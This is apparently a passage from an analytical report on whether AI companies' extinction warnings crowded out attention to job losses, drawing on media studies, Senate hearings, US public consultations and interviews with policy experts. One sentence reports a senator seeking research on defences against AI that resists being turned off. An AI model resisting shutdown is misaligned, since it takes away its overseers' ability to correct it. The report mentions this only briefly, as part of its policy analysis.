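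The choice of articles matters too. Birhane and colleagues searched for coverage around the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They kept only articles with at least one of 17 terms in the headline, mostly company names and words such as "summit", "policy" and "rule". The list did not include "extinction", "risk" or "jobs", so the study would have excluded a story headlined "Scientists fear AI could end humanity". The search periods fell between October 2023 and March 2025, so they missed the spring of 2023, when the company heads signed the statement on extinction, and the warnings of 2026. However, the British summit of November 2023 dealt largely with catastrophic risk, so such warnings were in the news for part of the time the study covered.

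The 25 articles from the experts' own pool also raise the totals. Red tape appeared in 28 per cent of them but only 11 per cent of the Reuters articles. This is unsurprising because the experts gathered their pool while discussing capture, so the Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary coverage.

The annotators often disagreed at first. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles, at least one in common in another 44, and none in common in 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped any mark they could not agree on. For example, one annotator read a report of a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic pressure on the German government. The other didn't, and the team eventually removed the label. Discussion catches careless mistakes, but another team using the same list might well reach a different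 total from 249. Birhane and colleagues give no figure for agreement on the narratives, which annotators wrote in their own words and the team grouped afterwards.

The researchers also state that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether any mechanism changed a rule. They counted articles about lobbying whether the lobbying succeeded or failed. Carpenter and Moss ask for proof that policy moved away from the public interest, so by their standard the study documents only attempts at capture. It is reasonably good evidence of what companies say in public when they resist rules, but poor evidence of what they say in private, which Kevin Wei and colleagues asked policy experts about in interviews.

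### Whom reporters quote

Critics say extinction warnings made technology executives the leading voices on AI. Studies of who gets quoted can test this, because some cover the years before executives gave such warnings.

In 2018, researchers analysed eight months of reporting on AI by six British news outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The institute's *An Industry-Led Debate*, which presents the findings, adds that coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims about what AI could do. Industry was therefore already leading coverage of AI five years before its chief executives signed the statement on extinction.

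Two studies found that news coverage of AI drew far more on companies than on civil society. Jonathan Tanner and John Bryden (2023), cited by Birhane and colleagues, analysed 1,000 articles for the research group Rootcause. Reporters quoted corporate figures far more often than anyone else, and no one from civil society was among the 25 most-quoted people or organisations. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat 2024) found that 67 per cent of the people the New York Times quoted on AI from January to March 2024 worked for commercial technology companies. Civil society organisations supplied 3.5 per cent of the people the newspaper mentioned.

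CARMA, which monitors the media for corporate communications departments, has published more recent figures. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) analysed 6,006 articles from 500 outlets in 45 markets between January and June 2026. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* describes an earlier study of 12,000 articles from 2025.

| Study | Coverage | Share of voices from industry |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | Six UK outlets, eight months, 2018 study | 33% of distinct sources |
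| Barakat | New York Times, January to March 2024 | 67% of people quoted |
| CARMA | 12,000 articles, 2025 | 43% of commentators were chief executives |
| Sanchis | 6,006 articles, January to June 2026 | 55% of commentators were chief executives or other senior executives |

The studies show that executives were prominent before, during and after the warnings, which supports Swoboda and colleagues' argument that executives owe their prominence to money and position. The table does not show a rise from 33 to 67 per cent, because its rows measure different things, and one newspaper's quotations can't represent six outlets' sources. Sanchis's summary puts chief executives at almost half of commentators, but her breakdown gives 30 per cent.

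In Sanchis's data, coverage that quoted chief executives was much more positive about AI than coverage that quoted any other group, largely because the executives talked about productivity and growth. So executives mostly used the press to promote the technology and seldom to alarm people about it. Reporters do not necessarily share their sources' enthusiasm. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers, in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found their coverage more nuanced and critical than earlier researchers had assumed.

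Labelling experts "pro-AI" can also hide a change in their message. In The Conversation's *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, Canadian researchers complain that technology reporters keep interviewing the same few pro-AI experts. Their leading example is Yoshua Bengio, whose name appears nearly 500 times in 344 articles, and they also list Geoffrey Hinton. Both men signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Years of being quoted had made them the obvious people to call, which probably helped their warnings get attention, as it would have helped almost anything else they chose to say.

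Barakat's study describes a Times article that named industry insiders as "AI experts" but gave only a sentence, with no names, to the "civil society groups and academics" who feared for jobs, elections and the truth. Yet she also lists "AI will cause mass job loss" among the headlines that dramatise the technology, next to "AI is capable of thinking for itself". Since she thinks a story about jobs can be part of the hype, counting such stories won't show whether readers learned anything useful about work.

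### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues based their argument that attention to AI's other harms had held steady on an analysis from late 2023. Its author, who works on AI governance and leans towards those worried about extinction, complained that critics and defenders of the warnings had both made their claims without looking for evidence. The analysis compared five indicators before and after the spring of 2023, when warnings of extinction first filled the news: government policy, Google searches, the Twitter followings of prominent critics, grants to organisations that work on present harms, and the history of environmentalism.

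The analysis of searches was the most careful. It estimated how searches on 14 topics changed when searches about extinction rose but general interest in AI did not, because general interest pushes up searches on almost every AI subject. The topics were algorithmic bias, AI ethics, copyright, autonomous weapons, five critics and five organisations.

For ten of the topics, the estimated effect was too small to distinguish from zero. For each standard deviation of extra interest in extinction, searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1 and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. An effect of 0.3 is modest, about the difference between an average day and one with more searches than 62 per cent of days.

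Warnings of extinction could distract from an issue even while interest in it grows. Searches for "copyright" rose by 1.3 standard deviations after the spring of 2023, although the model implies that talk of extinction limited the rise. Lawsuits or something else might have increased searches by more than the warnings reduced them. But the term also covers films, music and much else besides AI, so this is weak evidence of distraction.

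The analysis has three larger weaknesses. First, the model works only if nothing unmeasured affects searches for both extinction and the other topics, and many things might. A famous scientist's resignation, for example, could lead people to look up the danger and its critics on the same day. Second, searches for critics are a doubtful measure of interest in the harms they study. Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan all gained Twitter followers unusually fast around the time of the warnings, quite possibly because they were known for dismissing them. A reader who looks up Bender to find out why she thinks extinction is hype may learn nothing about wage theft. Third, none of the 14 topics is jobs, so the analysis provides some evidence on whether warnings displaced interest in bias but almost none on whether they displaced interest in layoffs.

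In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the May statement on extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. The warnings did not deter this funder. However, foundations take months to decide on grants, so Ford may have made its choice before the statement, and a funder already committed to a cause is the least likely to drop it.

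The analysis's main policy example was President Biden's executive order, which Swoboda and colleagues also cite. The analysis also reported that three of the four discussions about risk at the British summit concerned dangers linked to extinction, while one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. This helps the critics' case, though the organisers replied that existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and mass automation. That division of work is reasonable if those bodies do their part.

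The comparison with environmentalism was inconclusive. Climate change gets more attention at summits than air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. But rich countries had largely cleaned up their air before they took up climate change, and air pollution remained a concern in poorer countries.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites a study by Fast and Horvitz of 30 years of New York Times articles on AI. Fear of losing control of AI grew in those articles, as did hope that AI would improve healthcare. The study predates the companies' warnings, so the warnings cannot have started the fear.

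### Job losses in the coverage of 2026

Journalists and their supporters often say that sensational stories crowd out coverage of work. In *From Hype to Reality*, a study for the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, Fermiano and Goerg (2025) concluded that sensationalist narratives divert reporters from algorithmic bias and the effects on labour. They interviewed 12 specialists and surveyed 90 journalists in 32 countries in mid-2024. The survey respondents were volunteers and probably knew more than most reporters about AI's harms. Fermiano and Goerg also measured how often news stories paired AI with words such as "bias", "facial recognition" and "colonialism", but included no terms for jobs or extinction. They mainly blame excitement about what AI can do. Their conclusion may be right, but it is an informed judgement about the effects of enthusiasm and provides little evidence about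 the effects of warnings.

Job losses were the most common specific objection to AI in the articles Sanchis studied from the first half of 2026, making up 13 per cent of all objections. A vague category of "ethical concerns" made up 32 per cent, monopoly power 9 per cent, and military use and privacy 8 per cent each. Extinction had no category of its own and may have been counted under ethical concerns.

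She also tracked 16 storylines about AI, including "AI as an existential threat" and "AI will replace you". Neither was among the four leading storylines of the half-year, which were AI as a productivity miracle, AI as a trusted partner, the AI arms race and the need for guardrails. AI's opportunities were mentioned twice as often as its risks. On these figures, stories about job losses and stories about extinction both compete for space mainly with good news about productivity and coverage of rivalry between states.

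The change in coverage from 2025 to 2026 gives a weak test of the distraction claim. In 2025, the leading risk in the coverage was AI operating beyond meaningful human oversight, the category closest to loss of control. In the first half of 2026, cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook it. If concern about oversight had been displacing coverage of job losses, job losses might have moved up when that concern slipped, but they were not among the risks that overtook it. However, the category is much wider than catastrophe, since it also includes an unsupervised program that rejects loan applications.

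Sanchis's clearest finding about jobs is that executives made up 55 per cent of commentators on AI and trade unionists 1 per cent, so a reader would hear about layoffs mostly from the people ordering them. Eleven per cent of the coverage of chief executives and AI appeared in the context of layoffs. Of those articles, 52 per cent were negative in tone and 18 per cent were positive. Many executives responded by stressing retraining and tools that assist workers. Warnings of extinction don't explain the imbalance between executives and unions, since British coverage already leaned towards industry in 2018.

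The same data show that Anthropic's share of coverage of AI companies rose from 4 per cent in 2025 to 17 per cent in the first half of 2026, and Amodei's share of coverage of AI leaders rose by the same amount. CARMA had reported that Anthropic's emphasis on safety won it little extra goodwill in 2025. Sanchis thinks the message took hold only when the company clashed with the US government over military AI and export controls. The European AI & Society Fund points instead to Mythos, the model Anthropic withheld in April, and says that the company "supercharged its valuation" while warning about it. Both events happened in the first half of 2026, so the figures can't show how much each contributed to the rise. But they suggest that Anthropic's warnings brought it little publicity in 2025, when there was no such dispute or product.

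These comparisons need some caution. CARMA sells advice on reputation, and its 2025 study covered 37 markets, not 45. A worldwide total hides local differences. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that the share of articles about each kind of risk varied significantly between countries for every category except privacy and security. Sanchis's data also end in June, before the resignations and essays of September 2026. The same count for the second half of the year would be a much better test. If the distraction claim is right about the press, the share for job losses should fall below 13 per cent, or at least rise by less than we would expect from the layoffs.

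### Ethics and safety in OpenAI's own words

Companies can also narrow the subject through their choice of words. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted how often certain words appeared in 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 of its research publications, dated December 2015 to July 2025. "Alignment" here means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, so it is the term closest to fears of losing control.

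| Word on OpenAI's website | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| policy | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |

Only 16 of the 424 web articles used "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber contained the word. Research publications used it more, in 31 of the 180 the team checked, especially when outside academics were co-authors. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety. In their view, this favours technical staff and sidelines social scientists, the communities AI affects and questions of justice. They also cite earlier work on how OpenAI's executives deflected attention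 from labour displacement by presenting safety as a matter of catastrophe.

The counts support the point about ethics but not the one about catastrophe or labour. "Safety" in OpenAI's articles covers child safety, product testing and a committee, and much of the 2019 total comes from Safety Gym, a software package for training AI systems. Mentions of "alignment" fell from 57 in 2022 to 40 in 2024, while "safe" and "safety" rose more than tenfold. If OpenAI had been filling its website with talk of AI takeover, we would expect "alignment" to have risen. Wilfley and colleagues found a similar problem with the word "policy", which appeared 143 times in 2017 because researchers use it for the rule by which an AI agent chooses its actions.

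The totals are also not adjusted for how much OpenAI published. Mentions of "policy" grew sixfold between 2022 and 2024, so part of the growth in every row may reflect OpenAI publishing more. The "ethics" row may count articles where the other rows count mentions, because it adds up to 16, the number of articles that used such a word, although five of them used it more than once. The gap between 7 and 687 is too wide for that to matter. A more serious limitation is that the main results include no count for jobs, wages or extinction. OpenAI could have written often about unemployment without using the word "ethics", so the study can't show whether discussion of safety displaced discussion of work.

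*Unmitigated?* (2026) reviewed the public statements of the world's 1,000 largest companies and estimated that 62 per cent acknowledge no risk from AI, compared with 32 per cent of the largest 100. Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged the most risks. The risks companies most often acknowledged were discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, and fraud. Few companies mentioned AI that pursues the wrong goals.

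A critic could say this confirms the industry-interest claim, because the only companies eager to talk about danger are those whose products seem more powerful as a result. A defender could answer that developers know the most about the technology and face the most questions from regulators. The review doesn't show which explanation is right, because it records what companies acknowledge but not why. It also found that companies in the sectors most vulnerable to a given risk usually didn't mention it. For jobs, that silence may matter more than what AI developers say, because the companies that use AI will make most of the layoff decisions.

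## Studies of hearings and public consultations

Committees choose whom to invite to hearings, much as reporters choose whom to quote, so hearings are another measure of whose problems reach lawmakers. The transcripts also show how lawmakers responded. Anyone can answer a public consultation, so researchers can compare what citizens, companies and charities asked for with what the government then wrote. Neither record proves that a warning changed a law, but both are closer to government decisions than polls or newspaper articles are.

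### Six hearings and 21 witnesses

Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* covers six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people testified over 15 hours. The table groups the witnesses by the labels in Leach's appendix.

| Background | Witnesses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry | 8 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft |
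| Research, with ties to the industry | 3 | Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio, Margaret Mitchell |
| Formerly in the industry | 2 | Helen Toner, William Saunders |
| Academia, with no industry label | 4 | Stuart Russell, Woodrow Hartzog |
| News media and broadcasting | 3 | Roger Lynch of Condé Nast |
| Government | 1 | New Hampshire's secretary of state |

Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". She counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants in her text, but her appendix lists 21 people. Eight of the 21 had only an industry label, and another three were researchers with industry ties, making 11 in total, just over half. Including the two who had left OpenAI would make 13, but they hardly spoke for the industry. Toner had sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in 2023, and Saunders had quit the company and criticised it publicly.

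No witness at the hearings came from a trade union, and none was a labour economist. One hearing was about journalism, an occupation that AI threatens. Its witnesses were a journalism professor, the head of a magazine publisher and the heads of two trade associations, so senators heard from reporters' employers but not from working reporters.

None of the six hearings was mainly about employment. This is weak evidence of distraction, because the subcommittee deals with privacy, technology and the law, and a different Senate committee handles labour. The Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* lists nine forums that senators held in autumn 2023. One was about the workforce and another about "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", so by this crude count the two subjects got equal time.

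### Benefits, inevitability and China

Leach marked passages of one to six lines in the testimony and grouped them into themes. She identified three ideas that industry witnesses raised and senators repeated: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop its development, and American companies must lead it to protect American values. For example, Nvidia's chief scientist and Senator Cory Booker both said that the genie was out of the bottle. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party.

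Neither catastrophe nor lost jobs is among the themes. Catastrophe comes up in Leach's discussion of inevitability. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen". Leach's main example of lost work is historical, a mechanical tomato harvester developed by University of California researchers. It eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs, and many people dismissed its opponents as enemies of progress.

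If Leach is right, rivalry with China and promises of medical cures did more than fear of extinction to discourage senators from restraining AI companies. Birhane and colleagues found much the same arguments in news stories about AI policy.

Leach does not mention a second coder or count how often each theme appeared. Birhane's annotators often disagreed when they worked separately, so another reader of the hearings might well have found different themes. Leach was also looking for ideas that served the industry, which made her more likely to notice those than others, such as senators' regret over social media.

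The transcript of the first hearing also weakens Leach's suggestion that senators adopted the industry's promises and dropped its caveats. She quotes Senator Dick Durbin on AI's "enormous" potential, but in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) he makes that remark in his opening statement, before any witness has spoken. Blumenthal had already mentioned curing cancer. Altman's testimony that day therefore can't have persuaded either man, though companies may have done so earlier.

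Some passages can also be read differently. Altman said a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source developers and researchers. Leach takes this as an appeal to the American dream that distracts from the power of large firms. But Altman proposed licences for the most capable models at the same hearing, so he could equally have been asking to exempt small developers, which would lower the barrier to entry that critics fear. Leach also concludes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation that slows development. But a licence requirement could slow development, and Blumenthal later called for a new regulatory agency.

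### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM testified at the first hearing, two weeks before the company heads signed the statement on extinction. Blumenthal, the chairman, began by playing a recording of his voice, then revealed that software had cloned it and that ChatGPT had written the words. Before any executive spoke, he listed disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and fraud among the harms of AI. But he said "perhaps the biggest nightmare" was the displacement of millions of workers, who would need training and might have to relocate.

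Sam Altman suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing AI models "above a threshold of capabilities". He also supported international coordination and safety requirements for the most powerful models. According to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023), he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train such models, including his own.

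Montgomery, of IBM, asked Congress for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The riskiest uses would need impact assessments and tests for bias. Altman's proposed licence would burden OpenAI but might also hold back a rival approaching the threshold, while IBM's rules would fall partly on the businesses that use AI. IBM's approach could cover a program that rejects job applicants unfairly, which a licence for powerful models might not, but neither proposal would help translators who lose clients to AI.

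*Some quotes from Tuesday’s Senate hearing on AI*, a set of notes that a viewer posted online, records Blumenthal reminding Altman that he had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which was Blumenthal's own biggest fear.

Altman did not correct him. According to CNN (2023), he said AI would affect jobs and that dealing with this would need a partnership between industry and government, "but mostly action by government". He also said he was "very optimistic about how great the jobs of the future will be". Montgomery expected AI to eliminate some jobs and create others.

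According to Raw Story's *OpenAI CEO reveals his biggest fear to Senate panel*, Marcus thought current AI was unlikely to affect jobs immediately, though he expected far more capable systems to replace many workers eventually. He then pointed out that Altman's worst fear was not employment and that Altman had not told the senators what it was. Altman answered that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" and that this could happen in many ways.

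This exchange does not fit well with the claim that executives bring up extinction to change the subject. Blumenthal gave Altman an opening to discuss extinction by quoting a statement about it, but Altman talked about jobs until another witness pressed him.

Altman's answers on employment at the Senate hearing gave legislators little they could use. He proposed a licensing scheme for dangerous models but had no specific proposal for displaced workers, whom he left mostly to the government. A committee drafting a bill afterward would have had almost nothing on wages to start from. A commentary in The Japan Times (2023) contrasted his vague fear with Blumenthal's concrete one, and noted that the senators seemed to accept his view that jobs would get better. If company heads influence the agenda this way, they do it by bringing proposals about their own products, which they could do without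 predicting a catastrophe.

### Later hearings

Blumenthal raised the danger of losing control of AI without dropping his concern about jobs. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI* quotes him at a hearing with three witnesses, where he wanted an agency that would fund research on defences against AI that resists being turned off or that starts a nuclear response to an attack that never happened. *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, from his Senate office, quotes him reminding another set of witnesses that he had told Altman his own nightmare was mass unemployment. This evidence covers only one senator, but he decided what the subcommittee discussed.

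In May 2025 Altman appeared before a different Senate committee. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, complained that catastrophic risk was barely mentioned and extinction not at all. If such warnings had been crowding out discussion of jobs, their absence should have left more time for it. The effect on jobs did come up, but by this account the senators and witnesses spent nearly all their time on whether to block state regulation and how to stay ahead of China. The blogger worries about extinction, so the account may understate what else came up. It does suggest that rivalry with China took time that might have gone to catastrophic risk or jobs.

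### What commenters cite

US federal agencies must usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before making the rule final. Companies could exploit this by sending regulators more technical material than anyone else can match, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether companies do this on AI.

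The team found 40 proposals and requests for information that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. These came from ten agencies and drew 13,698 comments. The team removed comments under two pages, near-identical letters and supplementary files, which left 2,664. A language model extracted every source these comments cited, and the team checked its work against 101 documents they had labelled by hand. They adjusted for length when comparing types of commenter, since longer comments cite more. The table gives their statistical model's estimates of the number of citations in a comment of typical length.

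| Commenter | Citations |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 |
| Universities | 9.6 |

Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. More than half of commenters cited their own organisation's work, but 38 of them, including 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses, made 55 per cent of these citations. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. They also think it odd that an industry that calls for evidence-based policy supplies so little evidence.

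Citations are an imperfect measure of information, though. A company can describe tests of its own model without citing anything, and only the company may have that data. Trade associations, which often speak for businesses, cited more legal and government sources than the businesses did. Companies can also reach officials in other ways, such as lobbying. The study doesn't record what the cited sources argued, so we cannot tell whether anyone was warning regulators about extinction or layoffs.

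The team's filters matter for the distraction claim. They removed 10,452 short comments, at least 8,327 of them written by individuals. As an example of what it left out, the paper reprints parts of two near-identical letters, one from an artist in the animation industry and the other from the owner of a small business that serves entertainment companies. Both say that AI systems train on their work without consent and threaten to destroy American jobs or businesses.

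A study of evidence can reasonably leave out mass-campaign letters, but regulators also seem to give them little weight. Earlier research that the study cites found that mass campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules. Former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. A worker with a one-paragraph complaint is therefore at a disadvantage against any organisation with research staff, whether it writes about pathogens, data centres or bias.

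### The public's advice on the AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan, a statement of the government's priorities. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses. By then company heads had been warning of extinction for almost two years, so the responses can be used to check whether those warnings dominated what people asked the government to do.

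Warnings of catastrophe did not dominate individuals' requests. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP, found that 93 per cent of the responses came from individuals, and that about 95 per cent of those concerned AI and copyright, often its effect on artists. Copyright is partly a labour issue, because an illustrator who objects to a company training AI on her pictures is defending her income. The respondents were not a random sample, however, since creative workers had a specific grievance and, as the near-identical letters suggest, an organised campaign.

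Organisations asked for different things. IFP used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from 721 submissions and sort them into 20 topics, with some recommendations counted under more than one. Standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property were the most popular topics. IFP gives totals for the topics closest to its own interests:

| Topic | Recommendations |
|---|---|
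| Infrastructure | 1,129 |
| Security | 721 |
| Talent and education, including job displacement | 662 |
| Evidence of AI's risks | 605 |
| Government procurement | 476 |
| Basic science | 462 |
| Export controls | 194 |
| Open-source AI | 156 |

The totals for work and for risk look similar, but both categories are too broad to show which topic got more attention. Work includes visas for skilled immigrants and AI lessons in schools as well as retraining for displaced workers, and risk includes testing and incident reports for every sort of danger. The companies' omissions are more informative. Compared with other organisations, the developers of the most advanced models concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. When the government asked what they wanted, most did not cite catastrophe to justify their requests.

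Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, reached a similar conclusion by sorting the responses into six worldviews, one of which was concern about long-term and catastrophic risks. They found that advocacy for safety was "largely absent" from the industry, with Anthropic a notable exception. Anthropic wanted stronger export controls, and it wanted developers to test their models for national security risks if there was evidence of such risks. OpenAI, whose chief executive had suggested licences in 2023, now warned against "layers of laws and bureaucracy" and sought federal preemption, a national law that would override state laws on the same subject. This reversal is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted licences as a barrier to entry, although the company may simply have adapted its requests to a new president.

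Carvão and colleagues used a language model to assign the worldviews. In a trial, two models agreed about 85 per cent of the time, so many individual labels are doubtful. The team instructed the model to treat talk of a global AI race as a national security view. It gave the model no worldview centred on workers, so a union's submission would have had to go under a heading such as "public interest". Many of the 463 responses that fitted only one worldview were angry comments from people who feared job loss and called AI's use of creative work theft.

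The government published its plan in July 2025. *AI in every home*, by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared it with 755 comments from organisations. The plan took up their requests for AI education, worker training, energy and partnerships with industry, but left out copyright, federal privacy law and guardrails on high-risk uses. Individuals who wrote about their livelihoods therefore got a promise of training for workers but no answer on copyright. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used software to identify the main topics in the letters and the plan. It concluded that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and gave individuals' concerns less room.

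This could reflect regulatory capture, but officials and companies may also have agreed from the start, since Trump had ordered a plan to secure America's "global AI dominance" before asking for advice. A comparison of topics cannot show which explanation is right. It is better evidence on whether warnings distract from economic policy. The government passed over the public's main complaint about work even though most companies hardly mentioned catastrophe in the consultation, so warnings probably don't explain the neglect.

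*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares a US consultation on AI models that anyone can download with consultations on AI policy in Australia and Colombia. The US consultation drew 326 responses, 74 per cent of them from individuals. Australia's drew 510, and individuals wrote 36 per cent of those published. Colombia's drew 73, only one of which came from an individual. None of the governments publicised its consultation widely, and officials did not seem responsive to the comments. The paper does not compare how often people raised jobs and extinction. It also groups Colombian unions with the private sector, so readers cannot tell how many unions took part.

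### The House of Lords on distraction

In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee said in a report on large language models that fears of AI threatening human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. It did not dismiss catastrophe altogether, and recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. It also warned of regulatory capture, because officials increasingly needed the industry's expertise.

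The committee emphasised immediate dangers, including cyberattacks, child abuse images, terrorism and disinformation, and gave layoffs less prominence. It also thought that ministers, who had hosted the AI summit three months earlier, had become too preoccupied with a narrow idea of safety and were missing AI's economic opportunities. Both a trade union and an AI company that wanted lighter rules could cite this conclusion.

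The peers based their view on testimony and written evidence, and did not measure how ministers or officials spent their time. Their conclusion is an informed opinion that distraction was a danger in Britain, but weaker evidence that any particular policy had suffered. The committee had heard the warnings during its inquiry and still put other dangers first.

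## Interviews with policy experts and internal documents

Witnesses at a hearing know that the public will read what they say. To learn what AI companies ask for in private, researchers have interviewed people who deal with the companies' lobbyists, and journalists and campaigners have made governments release letters and minutes. A lawsuit has made some of the companies' early emails public, and reporters have talked to worried staff. These sources are better evidence of intent than a hearing transcript, although, as with Olney's letter about the railroad commission, a private document can't show what a government did because of it.

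### Seventeen interviews

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, report on 17 interviews about corporate influence on US policy for general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that can do many tasks. Wei held the interviews online in January and February 2024 and promised anonymity. The team found interviewees through lists of AI policy experts, web searches and personal referrals, and tried to include people of different political outlooks. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Two interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at US think tanks, an advocacy group and a foundation, and four with people at think tanks in the European Union and Britain.

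Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies, duties that fall on the businesses using a model instead of on its developer, and industry self-regulation. Wei and colleagues point out that leading companies are usually accused of the opposite, wanting strict rules to shut out rivals. Only three interviews touched on the use of policy to affect competition, and two of those interviewees doubted that it was happening. One said that developers had little to protect because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. That reason is now out of date, since Anthropic has sold shares to the public. The other said that barriers to entry didn't matter when a single training run cost a billion dollars. This still holds for start-ups, because a licence adds little to a cost that already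 keeps them out, but the rules could still hurt a challenger that can pay for the training.

Most interviewees also did not think that industry had captured US AI policy by then. They were more worried about how much influence companies had, and Wei and colleagues counted the channels of influence that interviewees considered important.

| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | What interviewees described |
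|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Workshops where companies tell officials which harms matter most |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with legislators |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding and computing power for researchers, who then advise governments |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how companies built their models |
| Status | 7 | Politicians' wish to be close to a famous chief executive |
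| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and events run jointly with news outlets |

Wei showed interviewees a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered. People recognise things on a list more easily than they think of them unprompted, so the counts are probably higher than an open question would have produced.

### Catastrophe and jobs in the interviews

Interviewees also feared regulation that puts too much weight on some goals and too little on others. They named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and one described a "battle for the soul of AI regulation". But Wei and colleagues quote nobody who complains that fear of extinction crowds out everything else. The closest they come is a table of possible bad outcomes, compiled from earlier writing, which includes rules that strike a poor balance between safety and justice. One of the two sources they cite for that entry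 is a 2023 article in The Atlantic called "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy".

Interviewees did describe other ways companies direct attention. A researcher on AI ethics thought that the focus on AI-generated text and images left policing, surveillance and military uses unexamined. Another complaint was that companies treat the demographic diversity of people in generated images as the main test of ethics. Wei and colleagues add that such misleading measures can detract from concern about AI's effects on labour markets and inequality. This is the study's only passage about distraction from labour issues, and the distraction it describes is a narrow version of bias, itself a present harm.

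Some company representatives seem to have influenced officials by downplaying AI's dangers. Interviewees said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as out of date and point instead to engineers who, because they build AI, supposedly know there is nothing to fear. Companies also told officials that regulation would mean losing an arms race with China, an argument that Birhane and colleagues also found in news coverage.

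The opinions of seventeen interviewees can show that a practice exists, especially when people describe it from experience or independently raise the same case. For instance, two interviewees separately brought up Cédric O, a former French minister who went on to advise the AI company Mistral and lobbied against European rules that would have covered it. The interviews can't show how common such lobbying is, because the sample was not random and included only two people who had worked in Congress. They also can't show that nobody in Washington thought concern about extinction was crowding out concern about jobs, because the interviewer asked about industry influence, and someone who blamed safety charities for the neglect of jobs would have had little reason to mention it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that other special interests can shape policy in ways the study did not cover.

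They also write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. However, they cite two TIME articles for this, not their interviews, and one of those articles is about OpenAI's requests to the European Union.

### What companies asked for in Brussels

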